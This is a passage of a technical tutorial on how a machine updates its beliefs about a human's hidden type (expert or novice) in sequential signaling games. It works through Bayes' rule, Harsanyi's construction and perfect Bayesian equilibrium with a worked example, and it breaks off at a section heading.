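# How a machine updates its belief about a human's private type in a sequential game, and why equilibrium requires that belief to be consistent

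## The game: a human who knows their type and a machine that does not

In a dynamic game of incomplete information, the players act in turn and at least one of them lacks a fact about another that affects the payoffs. Economists and political scientists use such games to study firms that know their own costs, workers who know their own ability, and states deciding whether to start a conflict. The same mathematics describes a person dealing with a machine. The person knows what they want, how skilled they are, or whether they mean harm. Game theorists call this private fact the person's type, and the machine has to guess it from what the person does. After each action the person takes, the machine revises its probabilities over the possible types. Those probabilities affect the machine's next move, so the person has a reason to care about them.

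In some models, the human and the machine are on the same side. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a human and a robot take turns, and only the human knows the goal, but both know the initial probability of each goal. In other models, the players are opponents. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), a defender knows which asset is the real one, and an attacker tries to infer it from the defender's actions.

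The shortest version of the game has two moves. Wolitzky (2024), in *Signaling Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the order of play:

1. Chance, which game theorists call "nature", draws a type θ from a set Θ. The probability of each type is p(θ), the prior, and no type has probability zero.
2. The human sees θ and takes an action a.
3. The machine sees a but not θ, and takes an action r.
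4. The human receives u_H(θ, a, r) and the machine receives u_M(θ, a, r).

Longer games repeat the second and third steps while θ stays fixed. The human's action is evidence about their type, and it also directly affects both players' payoffs. This direct effect distinguishes a signaling game from what Wolitzky calls cheap talk, where the informed player sends a message that does not itself change payoffs.

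### Harsanyi's move by nature

The lottery in the first step looks odd, since people do not draw their goals at random before using a machine. But the economist John Harsanyi found that it removes a difficulty that had held game theory back. Morris (2018), in *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*, recalls that von Neumann and Morgenstern, in their 1944 book, thought it unavoidable to assume that all players know the physical characteristics of their situation. Without that assumption, a regress begins. The machine's best action depends on what it expects the human's payoffs to be. The human's best action depends on what they think the machine expects, so the machine needs a belief about that too, and so on without end. In a Bayesian treatment, each level is a probability distribution over the distributions one level down. Harsanyi accepted that mathematicians could make this hierarchy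 rigorous, but thought any model built on it would be "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, replaced a game of incomplete information, in which players don't fully know the rules, with an equivalent game of imperfect information, in which they know the rules but haven't seen everything that has happened. A player's type is a list of everything they privately know, including the parameters of their payoffs and of their beliefs about others. In the new game, a lottery whose odds everyone knows assigns the types before anyone moves, and each player learns only their own. The machine therefore knows every payoff function and every probability but not which type the human drew, just as a poker player knows the deck but not the other hand.

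A player's type can cover more than tastes. Harsanyi listed three things a player might not know: what outcome a given set of strategies produces, how much another player values an outcome, and which strategies the other player can use. All three reduce to ignorance of payoffs. For example, a strategy that a player cannot use is equivalent to one that would always bring them a disastrous payoff. A single symbol θ can therefore stand for a goal, a level of skill or an intention without changing the mathematics.

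No one has to believe that the lottery actually takes place. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, distinguishes genuine ignorance about the game from unequal information about a real chance event. The difference matters for interpretation, but the same mathematical structure can represent both. Harsanyi's second interpretation, in which the player comes from a population that mixes types in certain proportions, suits a machine with many users. A prior of 0.4 on "expert" then means that four in ten of its users are experts.

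Harsanyi conceded that the version with a chance move has a small drawback, since it seems to imply that the human exists for a moment before having a type. Reinhard Selten suggested avoiding this by treating each type as a separate player. Each player picks a strategy, and then the lottery selects the one whose choice counts. Harsanyi regarded the two versions as essentially equivalent. Selten's is often easier to think about, because the expert and the novice become two people with their own interests, facing the same machine.

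The construction does not specify how anyone should play, so Harsanyi called it only a partial answer. For games where players move in turn, the usual solution concept is now perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies beliefs as well as strategies.

### What the common prior assumes

In Harsanyi's construction, all players start from the same probability distribution, and their beliefs differ only because they have seen different things. Economists call this the common prior assumption. *Fundamental Agreement*, a paper on its foundations, calls it the "Harsanyi doctrine".

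With several players who each have secrets, the assumption is demanding, because their separate beliefs must all fit a single distribution. Harsanyi called beliefs that do so "consistent", and Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, showed that the distribution behind them is then essentially unique. (Equilibrium theory uses the word for something else. There, beliefs are consistent when they follow from the players' strategies by Bayes' rule.)

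When only the human has private information, Harsanyi's condition holds automatically. The human knows θ, so there is no second prior to reconcile with the machine's. The machine's prior p must still be common knowledge, meaning that the human knows it, the machine knows that the human knows it, and so on. Slantchev (2008) explains why in the course notes *Game Theory*: the informed player chooses by predicting what the other player will do, which depends on the other player's beliefs. A human who did not know the machine's prior could not work out what the machine would conclude from an action.

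Economists have argued over whether the assumption deserves its central place. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Morris asks why economists accept personal utilities but resist personal probabilities, when standard expected utility theory derives both separately for each individual. In later slides, he also criticizes how economists apply Harsanyi's method. In principle, the method requires no common knowledge of anyone's beliefs, because a rich enough set of types can represent every level of beliefs about beliefs. But economists mostly use small sets of types, which reintroduce strong assumptions about those beliefs.

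A game with two types of human and one type of machine is about as small as such a model gets. It assumes the human knows exactly how likely the machine initially thought each type was. That is a strong assumption about someone using an unfamiliar product, and it may be the least realistic part of the setup. But it keeps the game simple enough to isolate the effect of the human's actions on the machine's belief.

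### Histories, information sets, strategies and beliefs

A history h is the list of actions taken so far, and the empty history ∅ is the list before anyone has acted. Actions are public, so the human and the machine always know the same history. Their information differs only in that the human also knows θ.

An information set is a set of positions that the player about to move cannot tell apart. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which chance flips a fair coin and an agent picks left or right, earning 1 for matching it. If the agent sees the coin, each result is a separate information set and the agent can always earn 1. If it doesn't, both results are in one information set, so the agent has to behave the same way in both and earns 0.5 on average whatever it does. In the game between human and machine, the human always knows the exact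 position (θ, h), but the machine observes only the history h, so its information set is {(θ, h) : θ ∈ Θ}, with one position for each type the human might be.

A strategy σ gives the probability of each action at each information set. The human's strategy is σ_H(a | θ, h). The machine's is σ_M(r | h), which omits θ because the machine does not observe it. If the players never forget what they did or saw, randomizing separately at each decision can produce the same outcome probabilities as randomizing once over complete plans. Kuhn proved this in 1953, and Garrido-Merchán restates it.

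The human's strategy has to specify what every type would do, including the types this human is not. Slantchev illustrates why with a firm deciding whether to build a plant while a rival decides whether to enter the market. The firm knows its building costs are low, but the rival does not, so the rival weighs what a low-cost firm would do against what a high-cost firm would do. To predict the rival's choice, the low-cost firm has to work out what it would have done with high costs. Similarly, an expert's best action can depend on how novices behave, because the machine cannot tell experts from novices in advance.

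A belief μ(θ | h) is the probability the machine gives to type θ at history h. Before any action, it equals the prior, so μ(θ | ∅) = p(θ). After each action, Bayes' rule revises it by weighting each type by how likely that type was to take the observed action. Magazinnik's MIT slides, *Dynamic Games of Incomplete Information*, require a belief at every information set, including those that play never reaches. The belief profile is the complete list of these beliefs.

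### The running example

A small game shows most of what can happen. The human is either an expert or a novice at some task and picks one of two modes, Manual or Guided. The machine sees the mode and then either defers, leaving the human in charge, or steps in.

The human gets 1 for being in the mode that suits them (Manual for an expert, Guided for a novice) and 2 more if the machine defers. The machine gets 1 for deferring to an expert or stepping in on a novice, and 0 otherwise. Each cell below lists the human's payoff first and the machine's second.

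| Human's type | Mode chosen | Machine defers | Machine steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Manual | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Expert | Guided | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Novice | Manual | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Novice | Guided | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs are from the "beer-quiche" game in Cho and Kreps's *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). In the original story, a man who is either strong or weak orders beer or quiche for breakfast, and an onlooker sees the order and decides whether to challenge him to a duel. Here the expert replaces the strong man, Manual mode replaces beer, and deferring replaces leaving the man alone.

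The machine's payoff in the table depends on the human's type and its own reply, so the human's choice of Manual or Guided matters to it only as evidence of that type. Both types of human gain twice as much from deferral as from the right mode. The expert and the machine both do better if the machine defers. The novice also wants the machine to defer, but doing so lowers the machine's payoff by 1. The game therefore mixes shared and opposed interests, unlike an assistance game, where human and machine have the same payoff.

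Six numbers describe the players' strategies and the machine's beliefs after the human moves. Two give the chance that each type picks Manual, σ_H(Manual | expert) and σ_H(Manual | novice). Two more give the chance that the machine defers after each mode. The last two are the machine's beliefs, μ(expert | Manual) and μ(expert | Guided).

The prior probability of an expert will be either 0.4, which makes novices the majority, or 0.9, as in Magazinnik's version of the beer-quiche game. The prior can change behavior even when every payoff stays fixed. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, an incumbent firm faces a market entrant that may be strong or weak. Accommodating the entrant earns the incumbent 1 in either case, while fighting earns −1 against a strong entrant and 2 against a weak one. If both types enter, the incumbent does better by fighting only when the probability of a strong entrant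 is below one third. The example sets that probability at 0.6, so the incumbent accommodates, and a weak entrant benefits from being hard to tell from a strong one.

### The circular problem

Suppose the human has picked Manual. The machine does better to defer if the human is probably an expert and to step in if the human is probably a novice, so it needs the belief μ(expert | Manual). This belief depends on the human's strategy σ_H as well as the prior. If only experts pick Manual, the choice identifies the human as an expert, but if everyone picks it, the machine learns nothing from the choice.

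But the human's strategy depends on how the machine will reply to each mode. A novice gives up 1 by choosing Manual, and would do so if it led the machine to defer, which is worth 2. The machine's reply is set by its strategy, σ_M, and depends on μ, the belief that the machine needs the human's strategy to compute.

Magazinnik gives an example in which one player's plausible belief gives the other a reason to act in a way that makes the belief wrong. Country A decides whether to start a conflict, and country B then gives way or escalates. B loses 4 if it gives way and either 8 or 3 if it escalates, and only A knows which. Suppose B expects, plausibly, that A will start a conflict only when B would lose 8 by escalating. B then gives way whenever A starts a conflict. But this gives A a reason to start one even when B would lose only 3 by escalating, since A would gain 4 instead of 0, so B can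 no longer infer from a conflict that escalating would lose it 8.

Larger models have the same structure. In *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025), a defender updates its belief from an attacker's movements, while the attacker plans those movements around the defender's changing belief. The title of *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026) refers to the two directions of the calculation. The forward calculation starts from the prior and updates beliefs according to how likely the strategies make each action. The backward calculation starts at the end of the game and finds good strategies, using the beliefs held at each stage. Each calculation needs the other's result, so a solution must consist of strategies and beliefs that are consistent with each other.

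## How one observed action changes the machine's belief

The circle of strategies and beliefs is easier to enter if the strategy stays fixed for a while. Suppose the machine already has a strategy σ_H for the human, from an equilibrium calculation or from data on past users. The human takes action a at history h, and Bayes' rule gives the machine's new belief in each type θ:

μ(θ | h, a) = μ(θ | h) · σ_H(a | θ, h) / Σ_θ′ μ(θ′ | h) · σ_H(a | θ′, h)

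Here μ(θ | h) is the machine's belief just before the action that the human has type θ, and σ_H(a | θ, h) is the likelihood, the probability that a human of type θ takes action a at history h. Their product is the joint probability that the human has type θ and takes action a. The denominator sums this product over all types, which gives the total probability of seeing the action, as *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* explains for an attacker watching a defender. Dividing by this total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

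In the running example, suppose the machine's prior probability that the human is an expert is 0.4, and each type picks the mode that suits it with probability 0.8, independently each time. This is an assumed habit, not an equilibrium strategy. The machine observes Manual, then Manual, then Guided.

| Action | Belief in expert before | Expert: belief × likelihood | Novice: belief × likelihood | Belief in expert after |
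|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.400 | 0.400 × 0.8 = 0.320 | 0.600 × 0.2 = 0.120 | 0.727 |
| Manual | 0.727 | 0.727 × 0.8 = 0.582 | 0.273 × 0.2 = 0.055 | 0.914 |
| Guided | 0.914 | 0.914 × 0.2 = 0.183 | 0.086 × 0.8 = 0.069 | 0.727 |

The first Manual choice moves the belief by 0.33 and the second moves it by 0.19, although the two choices are equally strong evidence. A single Guided choice then returns the belief to exactly what it was after the first Manual choice.

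### Odds and running totals

Odds make both facts obvious. The denominator is the same for every type, so it cancels when one divides the expert's new probability by the novice's:

μ(expert | h, a) / μ(novice | h, a) = [μ(expert | h) / μ(novice | h)] × [σ_H(a | expert, h) / σ_H(a | novice, h)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which equals 4 for Manual and 1/4 for Guided. A prior of 0.4 means odds of 2 to 3. One Manual raises the odds to 8 to 3, a second raises them to 32 to 3, and a Guided then lowers them to 8 to 3. Each Manual multiplies the odds by 4, but the probability rises by less as it nears 1.

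Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the ratio is called the "weight of evidence". *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good, 1979) dates Alan Turing's unpublished work using this arithmetic to 1940 or 1941. According to the technical note *List of Properties*, Turing measured the weight of evidence in bans, each worth ten decibans, by analogy with decibels. On that scale the machine starts at −1.8 decibans, adds 6.0 for every Manual and subtracts 6.0 for every Guided. A total above zero means the human is more likely than not to be an expert.

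The same calculation works for any number of types and actions. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) writes the joint probability of a type and a history as the prior times one likelihood for each past action, and then normalizes. Each likelihood depends on the history before that action. If both experts and novices usually stay in the mode they chose first, a second choice of Manual is weaker evidence than the first, and the order of the actions can affect the belief.

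### How much an action reveals

Each row below gives a strategy for the human and the beliefs it leads to, starting from 0.4.

| Human's strategy | Chance expert picks Manual | Chance novice picks Manual | Belief after Manual | Belief after Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pooling on Manual | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | undefined |
| Pooling, at random | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Semi-pooling | 1 | 0.5 | 0.571 | 0 |
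| The habit above | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.727 | 0.143 |

Under a separating strategy, one action reveals the type, so the machine becomes certain of it. Under pooling, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief doesn't change. This holds even if the human's choices are random, as when both types pick Manual 70% of the time. In the semi-pooling row, Guided reveals a novice, while Manual only raises the odds of an expert, because half the novices choose it too. The undefined entry is zero divided by zero, since neither type was expected to pick Guided, so the machine's belief there has to come from something other than Bayes' rule.

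### Whose strategy goes into the formula

Game theorists take σ_H from the equilibrium, but a robot working with a person can't. In the construction task of *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), the human and the robot each have a private target view of what they are building. The robot doesn't know the human's decision rule, so it needs a model of how people with each goal would act and speak before it can apply Bayes' rule.

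Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, give the robot several plausible policies for each goal. The likelihood of an action under a goal is the plain average of its probability under those policies. This is an approximation, because the weights stay equal at every step and the robot never learns which policy the person is following. An exact version would treat each pair of goal and policy as a separate type. For the cooking simulations, which had 30 recipes and many possible orders of steps, the team trained a neural network on 300,000 action sequences to output the belief directly. It identified the right recipe 83.86% of the time on sequences outside its training data.

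The machine's belief after an action depends on how it models the human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* defines one robot that assumes the human ignores how the action will affect its belief, and a second that assumes the human has taken the first robot's update into account. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they use different likelihoods for the action given the human's type.

The formula also doesn't respond to a change of strategy that the machine doesn't know about. Suppose novices secretly start to pick Manual every time, while the machine still expects them to do so only 20% of the time. After one Manual, its belief still goes to 0.727, though with the true likelihoods it would be 0.348. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015) make this explicit in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*. When they check whether a player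 would gain by deviating, they hold fixed the update rule derived from that player's equilibrium strategy. A human who deviates can therefore influence the machine's belief only through the actions they choose, because the belief that follows each action is already fixed.

### The average belief does not move

Before the human acts, the machine can work out how likely each action is and what it would believe afterwards. If the likelihoods are correct, the average of those future beliefs is exactly the current one. Write P(a | h) for the total probability of action a, which is the denominator of Bayes' rule. Multiplying each possible new belief by the probability of reaching it cancels that denominator:

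Σ_a P(a | h) · μ(θ | h, a) = Σ_a μ(θ | h) · σ_H(a | θ, h) = μ(θ | h)

The last step holds because a type's action probabilities sum to one. In the example, the machine expects Manual with probability 0.44 and Guided with probability 0.56, so the average of its updated beliefs is 0.44 × 0.727 + 0.56 × 0.143 = 0.4, which equals its prior belief. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale.

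The machine's average belief after a choice equals its prior belief of 0.4 when the average is calculated with the machine's own probabilities. An expert, who knows θ, expects the machine's belief to rise from 0.4 to 0.61 after one choice, and a novice expects it to fall to 0.26. The equality also fails if the machine's likelihoods are wrong. If both types actually picked each mode half the time, the machine's belief would move to 0.435 on average after one choice, even though the choice contained no information about the human's type.

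*Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) points out that a rational belief can usually drift in a foreseeable direction, because the martingale property requires only that the expected change be zero. Suppose a machine gives probability 0.1 to a user being malicious, and that malicious users do something incriminating 10% of the time, while honest users never do. The next action will be innocent with probability 0.99, and the belief will then fall to 0.091. After another innocent action it will be 0.083. An incriminating action would raise the belief to 1, and this rare jump offsets the small declines on average.

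The property also makes it possible to check a sequence of beliefs without knowing the human's strategy. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures movement as the sum of squared changes in a belief π, and uncertainty as π(1 − π). For a Bayesian with a correct model, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the running example, both are 0.084 for the first choice of mode.

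This limits how often a rational observer can change their mind. A belief that starts at 0.5 has an uncertainty of 0.25, so its expected movement is at most 0.25, and the chance of total movement above 5 is at most 5%. Augenblick and Rabin lower that 5% cutoff from 5 to 2.69. A machine whose belief about a user swung eight times between 0.2 and 0.8 would exceed the lower cutoff. They also tested an algorithm that predicts the winner of baseball games play by play, and found that its beliefs moved slightly too little for the uncertainty it resolved. A failed test shows that something is wrong with the prior, the likelihoods or the arithmetic, but not which. A pass is weak evidence, since a machine that ignored the human would also pass, with no movement and no fall in uncertainty.

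A belief eventually settles, though not necessarily on the truth. Castellon Koltun and colleagues use this fact in a game between opponents, only one of whom knows the state. The uninformed player adopts a strategy suited to its current belief and changes strategy only once the belief has moved far enough. Because the belief settles, the player does so only finitely many times. But the player must know the opponent's strategy to compute the belief, so this method gives a reply to a known strategy, not a plan that works against every opponent.

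### Types the machine has ruled out

The old belief is a factor in the numerator of Bayes' rule, so a type with probability zero stays at zero for as long as the rule applies, however many actions the machine observes. But if the machine starts with a belief of 0.001 that the human is an expert, five choices of Manual in a row multiply the odds by 1,024 and make "expert" more likely than not.

A type's probability can be zero for two reasons. The designer may have left the type out of the model, as when a person cooks a thirty-first recipe alongside a robot programmed with thirty. Or the human may take an action that has zero probability for that type under the model. A cook who reaches for the wrong jar once can then permanently rule out their own recipe. This is one reason to use softmax models of human choice, which give mistakes some probability.

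The set of types the machine considers possible can therefore only shrink as the game proceeds. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022) establishes the same result for players who are unsure of both each other's types and how many steps ahead the others reason.

### What the machine's own moves can do

After the human acts, the machine replies with an action r. The machine learns nothing about the human's type θ from its own reply, because its strategy σ_M(r | h) does not depend on θ. Including the reply in Bayes' rule would multiply the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same number, which cancels.

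In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, this result requires an explicit assumption because the attacker also moves around a map and sees where it ends up. The paper assumes that, given the rest of the history, neither the attacker's move nor its new position provides any information about which asset is real. It also keeps the payoffs hidden until the game is over. Without such conditions, a reply could produce evidence indirectly. If a machine steps in and the task then goes wrong in a way that only happens with novices, the outcome reveals that the human is a novice, even though the decision to step in revealed nothing about the human's type.

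The machine's move can, however, make the human's next action more informative. Ghose and colleagues call a state a critical decision point if the human's likely next action there depends strongly on their goal. They score each state by summing the differences in action probabilities between each pair of goals. Their robot looks several turns ahead and picks a move that is useful under many goals and leads towards a high-scoring state. In one of their examples, the robot can't tell whether the person is making oatmeal or a parfait, so it fetches a spoon, which both need. The person then gets either salt or sugar, which shows the robot which dish they are making.

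In simulated cooking, where a recipe took 18.7 steps on average, Ghose and colleagues found that this robot and its partner needed 0.70 extra steps. The figure was 7.02 for a robot that sought the largest immediate gain in information, and 11.0 for one that updated its belief without steering the human. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of steering, because the method also favors moves that help whatever the goal turns out to be. The simulated cooks also followed their recipes regardless of what the robot believed, whereas a human with a reason to hide their type might anticipate a critical decision point and avoid it.

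### What the belief keeps from the past

To judge a fixed type, the machine can discard the list of past actions and keep only its current belief. A machine that has seen Manual once and a machine that has seen Manual, Manual, Guided both hold odds of 8 to 3. If both then see the same action, and its likelihoods are the same for both, their odds will stay equal.

The machine needs a record of past actions as well as a belief about the goal, because the human's strategy may depend on the history. In the robot kitchen, once the ingredients common to salad and stew are on the table, whether the kale goes into the bowl or the pan is informative. When Ghose and colleagues tested a version that ignored past actions in judging which states were informative, it took 9.46 extra steps instead of 0.70 and fetched combinations of items that no recipe used.

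Vasal and colleagues prove a stronger statement for games in which several players have independent private types. Players who base their strategies only on the public belief and their own current type can achieve any payoffs that they could achieve with strategies based on the full history. However, if players in equilibrium switch to these simpler strategies, the new strategies may not form an equilibrium.

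### When the type changes

People learn, lose interest and change their minds. If the type can change between actions, the machine needs a second step after each update, usually called prediction. Let Q(θ′ | θ) be the probability that a human of type θ has become type θ′ by the time of their next action. The belief to carry forward is

μ_next(θ′) = Σ_θ Q(θ′ | θ) · μ(θ | h, a)

Vasal and colleagues combine the two steps in one formula. They also let Q depend on the actions taken, so practice in Manual mode could turn novices into experts faster.

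Suppose that after each action a novice becomes an expert with probability 0.1, and experts never lose their skill. After the first Manual, the machine's belief that the human is an expert is 0.727 as before, but the prediction step raises it to 0.755 before the next choice. The belief is 0.775 after Manual, Manual, Guided and 0.851 after Guided, Manual, Manual. With a fixed type, both orders would give 0.727. When the type can change, an early Guided counts for less because the novice who chose it may have become an expert afterward.

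Prediction also changes two of the properties above. Even before it observes anything, the machine can expect its belief in a type to rise, so the average of its future beliefs equals the predicted belief, not the current one. A type with zero probability can regain positive probability if some other type can turn into it.

*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter of this kind in the same sort of kitchen, using 870 ordered pairs of recipes and simulated cooks who could abandon one recipe for another. The filter looked only at recent actions and had trouble after a switch. The team's own robot kept several candidate subsets of the cook's past actions and checked whether each fitted some recipe. If none did, it inferred that the cook had changed goals. It also steered the cook towards actions that would reveal the goal. After a switch, this robot identified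 the new goal sooner than the filter did. When the cook never switched, both stopped making wrong guesses at about the midpoint of the task.

A belief over current goals leaves out too much for the filter to work well here. According to the paper, this weakness is not inherent in Bayesian inference. If the human switches from making a smoothie to making a parfait, berries already fetched are still useful but a blender is not, so the likelihood of the next action depends on when the switch happened. A fuller Bayesian model would include the time of the switch in the type, but the machine would then have to track many more types.

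Some hidden states change faster than others. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), a study of lane changes by self-driving cars, separates a driver's quick tactical reactions from slow changes in their perceptions over repeated encounters. Its controller tracks both with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a large set of weighted guesses.

### Beliefs that use no strategy

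All of these updates depend on σ_H. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2015) defines a "signaling-free" belief that doesn't depend on it. To compute this belief, the machine updates as if past actions had been fixed in advance. It uses the actions' effects on the world and any other observations, but infers nothing from the fact that the human chose those actions.

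Suppose the human picks Manual and then passes a test that experts pass 90% of the time and novices 50%. The signaling-free belief uses only the test result and rises from 0.4 to 0.545. The ordinary belief also multiplies the odds by 4 for the choice of Manual, and rises to 0.828. If there is no test and the type is fixed, the signaling-free belief stays at 0.4. It would change if Manual gave novices practice that could make them experts, because an action's effect on the type doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

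Ouyang and colleagues use this belief mainly to rule out states. If it gives a state probability zero, no strategy could have produced that state, so a rational player should also give it probability zero, even where Bayes' rule is undefined.

In some games the signaling-free belief is the only consistent one. Beliefs then don't depend on strategies, so the machine can calculate its beliefs first and find the best strategies afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues identify one class of such games, in which private information stops mattering to everyone, including its owner, once the current move is over. If the information still affects what its owner will do later, the other players have a reason to infer it, even if it has no direct effect on their payoffs.

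The game of experts and novices is well outside that class, because the machine's payoff depends directly on the type. With a signaling-free belief of 0.4, the machine would step in whatever the human chose. The human would then have no reason to pretend, so experts would pick Manual and novices would pick Guided. Each choice would reveal the type completely, but the machine's belief would stay at 0.4.

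## Why an equilibrium has to include beliefs

Once the machine treats the choice of mode as evidence, novices gain by picking Manual too, which weakens the evidence. Nash equilibrium handles this mutual dependence by specifying only the players' strategies. That is enough for decisions the players expect to face, but not for decisions they don't expect.

### What Nash equilibrium leaves unchecked

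A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. The gains are averages over everything that may happen, calculated before the game starts. Suppose the machine is planning its reply to Manual. Compared with planning to step in, planning to defer changes its expected payoff by

0.4 · σ_H(Manual | expert) − 0.6 · σ_H(Manual | novice)

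because the machine gains 1 on every expert who picks Manual and loses 1 on every novice who does. This difference also equals P(Manual) · [2μ(expert | Manual) − 1], where P(Manual) is the total probability of Manual. If anyone picks Manual, the difference is positive exactly when the belief is above 1/2. A machine that maximizes its average payoff in advance therefore also replies correctly when someone picks Manual, as if it had consulted a belief.

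If nobody picks Manual, P(Manual) is zero, so every planned reply to Manual has the same expected payoff, including replies that would be foolish if someone did pick it.

Suppose the machine has a third reply, locking the user out, which gives the human −5 and the machine −1 whatever the type and mode. Suppose also that both types pick Guided, and that the machine steps in after Guided but would lock out anyone who picked Manual. The machine earns 0.6, the most it can get from people who always pick Guided. The expert gets 0 and the novice 1, and either would get −5 by switching to Manual. No one gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Yet if someone did pick Manual, the machine would do better to defer or to step in, whoever the person was, so it would have no reason to carry out the threat that keeps both types on Guided.

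Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, gives a market version. An incumbent firm earns 50 if it shares the market with an entrant. If it fights, it earns 0 against a strong entrant and 1 against a weak one. Fighting earns less than sharing in both cases, but there is still a Nash equilibrium in which the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. Battigalli (2026), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, finds the same flaw in Bayesian equilibrium, which is Nash equilibrium applied to games with types. A type's strategy may contain bad replies at any history that has probability zero.

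### Why subgame perfection seldom helps

When every player can see everything that has happened, game theorists remove such threats by requiring the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the whole game. A subgame starts at a single position, contains everything that can follow it, and never separates two positions that a player cannot tell apart. A strategy profile that meets this requirement is called subgame perfect.

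The subgame perfection test has few subgames to check when one player has a hidden type. After Manual, the machine may be facing an expert or a novice. These two positions lie in one information set, so neither can start a subgame, and the only subgame is the entire game. The lockout equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect. The MIT lecture notes *14.126 Game Theory* (Manea, 2010) make the same point about longer games in which chance draws the types at the start, even if everyone observes every later action. Rasmusen writes that the implausible equilibrium in the market example "escapes elimination by a technicality".

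A human strategy that reveals the type does not create a proper subgame either, because subgames depend on which situations the rules leave a player unable to tell apart, not on what the player has inferred. If only experts pick Manual, the machine may be certain after seeing Manual that it faces an expert, but the rules still allow a novice to have picked it. Play after the first move would contain a proper subgame if the rules themselves disclosed the type, for example through a public and infallible test.

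Reinhard Selten introduced the subgame requirement in 1965 but came to think it insufficient. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he describes the earlier use of the word "perfect" as premature, renames the old idea "subgame perfect" and proposes a stricter one.

The machine needs probabilities for the human's type before it can treat the play after Manual as a new game. The subgame test does not provide them, but a belief μ(θ | Manual) does. The remaining play is then equivalent to a game that begins by drawing the human's type at random with those probabilities, and we can check whether the players' strategies are optimal in that game. As Manea explains, the start of a new period becomes a separate game only after one specifies the posterior beliefs.

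### The two conditions

In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) made beliefs an explicit part of the solution. A candidate for equilibrium is an assessment (σ, μ), which pairs a strategy profile σ with a belief profile μ and has to pass two tests.

The first is sequential rationality. At every information set, the player's strategy for the rest of the game must be optimal given the belief held there and the other player's strategy. Write U_M(σ_M, σ_H | θ, h) for the machine's expected payoff from history h onward if the human has type θ. For every history h at which the machine moves and every alternative strategy σ′_M, the condition is

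Σ_θ μ(θ | h) · U_M(σ_M, σ_H | θ, h) ≥ Σ_θ μ(θ | h) · U_M(σ′_M, σ_H | θ, h)

The human knows θ and h, so the human's condition contains no belief. It requires each type's strategy to be optimal against σ_M from every history onward. In the running example, sequential rationality requires the machine to defer if it assigns probability above 1/2 to the user being an expert, and to step in if that probability is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, it may do either or randomize. Locking the user out is not optimal at any belief.

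The other test is on-path consistency, which requires the belief at any history the strategies reach with positive probability to follow from the prior and those strategies by Bayes' rule. Kreps and Ramey (1987) describe on-path beliefs the same way in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*. At other histories, Bayes' rule does not determine the belief, and theorists disagree about what to require instead.

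An assessment that passes both tests is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) in the weakest sense. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 2*, calls it weak PBE, while Bonanno (2015) prefers "weak sequential equilibrium". Stronger definitions add rules for beliefs off the equilibrium path. Battigalli complains that economists use the term PBE widely without a universally accepted definition, and Wolitzky advises anyone applying it to state which version they mean.

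### Strategies and beliefs as a fixed point

The two tests run in opposite directions. Let B(σ) be the beliefs that Bayes' rule derives from a strategy profile, and let R(σ, μ) be the set of strategy profiles in which each player replies optimally to σ and μ. An equilibrium (σ*, μ*) satisfies

μ* = B(σ*) wherever Bayes' rule applies, and σ* ∈ R(σ*, μ*)

Mathematicians call this a fixed point because deriving beliefs from σ*, and then optimal replies from those beliefs, can return σ* itself. The prior is given, but every later belief is part of the solution, which is why Rasmusen holds that strategies alone cannot define an equilibrium under asymmetric information.

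A player's strategy has to serve that player's interests, but Rasmusen notes that checking an equilibrium never involves asking whether a player benefits from holding a belief. A machine might earn more if it were stubbornly convinced that every user was a novice, because novices would then stop pretending. But if that belief is false, consistency rules it out on the equilibrium path.

In longer games, sequential rationality applies to whole plans, and checking each choice separately can give the wrong answer. Bonanno constructs a player who moves twice. The player is certain at the first move of being at one of two positions, and certain at the second of having come from the other. Each choice is optimal if the other stays fixed, and the plan earns 1, but changing both choices would earn 2. This happens because the player's beliefs contradict each other. Battigalli shows that checking one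 change at a time is enough if the player updates by Bayes' rule from each decision to the next whenever possible, and doesn't treat their own moves as evidence about the opponent. This result, the one-deviation principle, greatly reduces the work because the number of complete plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

### Solving the running example at a prior of 0.4

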